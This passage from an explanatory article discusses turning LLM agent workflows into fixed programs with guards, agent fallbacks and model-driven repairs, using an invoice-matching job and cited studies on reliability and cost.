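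After eight months, fixed programs handled about 45% of the work, hybrids 30% and the agent 25%. The agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, although the number of incidents had doubled. The change in the mix could explain this by itself. Taking the middle of each token range, an average incident would now use

0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens

which is 72% less than the agent's 30,000. However, Malik reports totals from one organisation without a comparison group, so cheaper models or easier incidents may have contributed.

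An invoice job that runs once a night would need at least 60 nights to pass both stages. Fifty nights without a disagreement would still be weak evidence of 99% consistency, because if the model makes one classification a night, its true error rate could be almost 6%. Human review of the final logic is therefore important, since an accountant can recognise a wrong rule that happened to work on all 50 nights.

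### Keeping a model inside fixed code

People can also write the fixed part themselves. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes the procedure as code, which calls a model only for limited tasks such as summarising an error log. In a test of travel planning, this method produced a fully valid plan for 35.6% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the best competing agent.

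The researchers then gave the competing agents the same rules in their prompts. On 100 tasks, the best of them scored 24.5, compared with 37.2 for the coded version. An agent told not to visit the same restaurant twice can still do so on day five. Code can prevent this by removing the restaurant from the list of options.

Qiu and colleagues also describe a working system that diagnoses memory faults on servers. One diagnostic command briefly freezes the server, so the code refuses to run it while the server is handling customers. Before the team added this rule, about six incidents a quarter involved running the command on a server that was handling customers. No incidents did afterwards. The same kind of rule could stop the invoice program from posting to a cancelled order, even if a model suggests it.

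### The invoice job in three step types

| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| Load the invoices, orders and delivery notes | EXECUTE |
| Read the fields of an invoice that arrives as a data file | EXECUTE |
| Read the fields of a scan or letter | GENERATE |
| Look up the purchase order by its number | EXECUTE |
| Find the order if the number is missing or garbled | DECIDE, from the supplier's open orders and "none of these" |
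| Compare the suppliers and the amounts | EXECUTE |
| Find the likely reason for a different amount | DECIDE, from part delivery, freight, tax and "unknown" |
| Post the invoices that pass every test | EXECUTE |
| Write a note on an unusual case | GENERATE |
| Send the email | EXECUTE |

Four of the ten steps need a model, and on most invoices the program will skip all four. The part that handles a missing number might look like this:

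```
po = orders.get(inv.po_number)
if po is None:
    options = open_orders(inv.supplier_id) + ["none of these"]
    choice  = DECIDE("Which order does this invoice belong to?", options)
    exceptions.add(inv, "no such order", suggestion = choice)
```

The model may still suggest a different order on another run. But it can only suggest one of that supplier's open orders, and the accountant sees the suggestion before anyone posts the invoice. A wrong note in the email can't change the ledger, though it can mislead the accountant.

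An engineer can also calculate the maximum number of model calls in advance. If 15 invoices a night each need one or two DECIDE steps and a note, the program makes at most 45 short calls, plus one for each scan. The company has to pin and retest only the models behind these calls.

### Does a compiled script break as easily as the old one?

A compiled script contains the same kind of fixed rules as a hand-written one, so it can also break when a supplier switches from "4471" to "PO-4471". Compiling a script may therefore seem to recreate the problem that led the company to consider an agent. Supporters of compiled workflows reply that the program can detect an unfamiliar case, hand it to an agent, and have a model repair the code.

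#### Guards

A guard is a check that must succeed before the program uses a rule. Sabouri and colleagues' programs keep values from earlier runs, such as which sheet of a workbook "LA" refers to, and call a model only if the stored value doesn't fit. In their tests, the programs used stored values to answer 37 of 49 such questions.

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) applies guards to programs that click and type on a screen. Before each action, the program checks that the screen looks as expected and calls the agent if it doesn't. When the program successfully repeated a website task, it was 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. The guards themselves made a difference of only 0.67 of a task out of 15, which could be chance. Screens rarely changed during these tests, so the guards had little to detect.

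Guards also miss errors that nobody wrote a check for. One of Li's programs filled in a contact form and pressed "Save" without an error, but no contact appeared on the phone. Li therefore repeats each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if a separate check confirms the result. With this test, the system solved an average of 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks on its second attempt than on its first. Without it, the system solved 1.4 fewer, because it kept reusing faulty programs. A company can't repeat real payments this way, so it would have to test a new invoice program on a copy of the ledger.

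For the invoice job, a guard could require every order number to be four digits. "PO-4471" fails this check, and the program can report "unfamiliar order number" instead of "no such order". The invoice goes on the exceptions list either way, but the accountant can see from the new message that the format has changed. It is harder to detect when a supplier starts stating totals without tax, because the total is still an ordinary number. The 1% test will catch most of these invoices but won't identify the cause.

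#### Falling back to the agent

When a guard detects an unfamiliar case, the program can stop or call an agent. El Yadouni and Li tested stopping with a task that requests money through a payment app. They had three examples of the task, and in each of three trials they built the workflow from two examples and tested it on the other. It passed twice. In the third trial, the recipient was in the phone's contacts, but in both examples used to build the workflow, the recipient had been found in the payment app. The workflow stopped without requesting any money.

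An agent could probably have found the recipient, but it might also have chosen the wrong person. El Yadouni and Li point out that sending a familiar case to the agent only adds an agent run, while using the wrong fixed workflow may carry out the wrong procedure. A program should therefore apply its rules only when they clearly fit the case.

Automatic recovery can also produce wrong answers that look reliable. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a test with 216 counting tasks in which a data source was faulty but gave no error message.

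| When a check detects a problem | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the result automatically | 79 | 102 | 35 |
| Withhold the answer | 41 | 53 | 122 |

The automatic repair gave more correct answers but also 49 more wrong ones, which it marked as verified. The 53 wrong answers in the second row came from faults the check couldn't detect. The extra mistakes might be acceptable in a news summary but not in a ledger, so the fallback agent should only propose postings for an accountant to approve. This also prevents an agent that takes over mid-run from posting an invoice the program has already posted.

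#### Repairing the program

A fallback deals with tonight's invoices, but the program will fail on the same format tomorrow. The company can give a model the program and the invoices it couldn't handle, and ask for a corrected version. For the new order numbers, the change might be one line:

```
- po = orders.get(inv.po_number)
+ po = orders.get(inv.po_number.removeprefix("PO-"))
```

An engineer can review this change in a minute and see that it doesn't affect the tolerance. The company should then run the new version on its stored data from past nights, as it would with any other update.

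In Malik's system, part of this process is automatic. A firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke a fixed program. The system moved the task back to the hybrid stage, where a model could read the new format, and returned it to a fixed program after a series of successful runs. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) proposes a narrower repair for programs that operate websites. If a button has moved, a model finds it again but can't change the order of the steps. Chundru hasn't measured how often such repairs would be needed.

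A repaired program can run normally and still be wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs after updates to programming languages and a database. One of the updates made Python's `sum()` function more accurate, so new totals no longer matched those in old ledgers. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the update's release notes, reduced this to 6.5%.

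Those repairs combined ready-made pieces of code. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input helped less in one case, with the share of wrong programs that passed falling only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model. For the invoice job, an unusual input might be an order number such as "PO-4471-B". A repair that deletes everything except digits would match it to order 4471, which may be a different order.

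### When the fallback runs often

An agent fallback has little effect on reliability if it runs rarely, but if it runs every night, the job depends on the agent again. If the program handles familiar invoices correctly, the agent misjudges 1% of those it receives, and nobody reviews its decisions, errors rise in proportion to the number of invoices sent to the agent.

| Invoices the agent handles per night | Errors per year | Nights without an error |
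|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 96% |
| 20 | 73 | 82% |
| 100 | 365 | 37% |
| 200 | 730 | 13% |

The real figures would probably be worse, because the fallback receives the unusual invoices and the agent may misjudge more than 1% of those.

The savings shrink too. If a share f of runs needs the agent after the program has tried, the break-even point becomes

n = C / ((1 − f) × a − r)

For the artists task, a fallback on half the runs would raise the break-even point from 50 runs to 100.

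In Li's test on 12 website tasks, the system had hardly any programs to reuse because its check on new programs rejected about 83% of them. On the second attempt, it solved an average of only two tasks without a fallback and 6.25 with the agent as a fallback, compared with 7.25 on the first attempt. The second attempt used about 65,000 tokens and the first about 50,000, so repeating the tasks saved no tokens.

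A fallback can also hide that the program has stopped working. If the agent handles a supplier's new format well enough, the accounts department may not notice for three months that the program fails on it. Ordinary code should therefore count the fallbacks each night and record the reason for each. If the number rises from four to 20 and 16 of them come from one supplier, an engineer knows which rule to repair.
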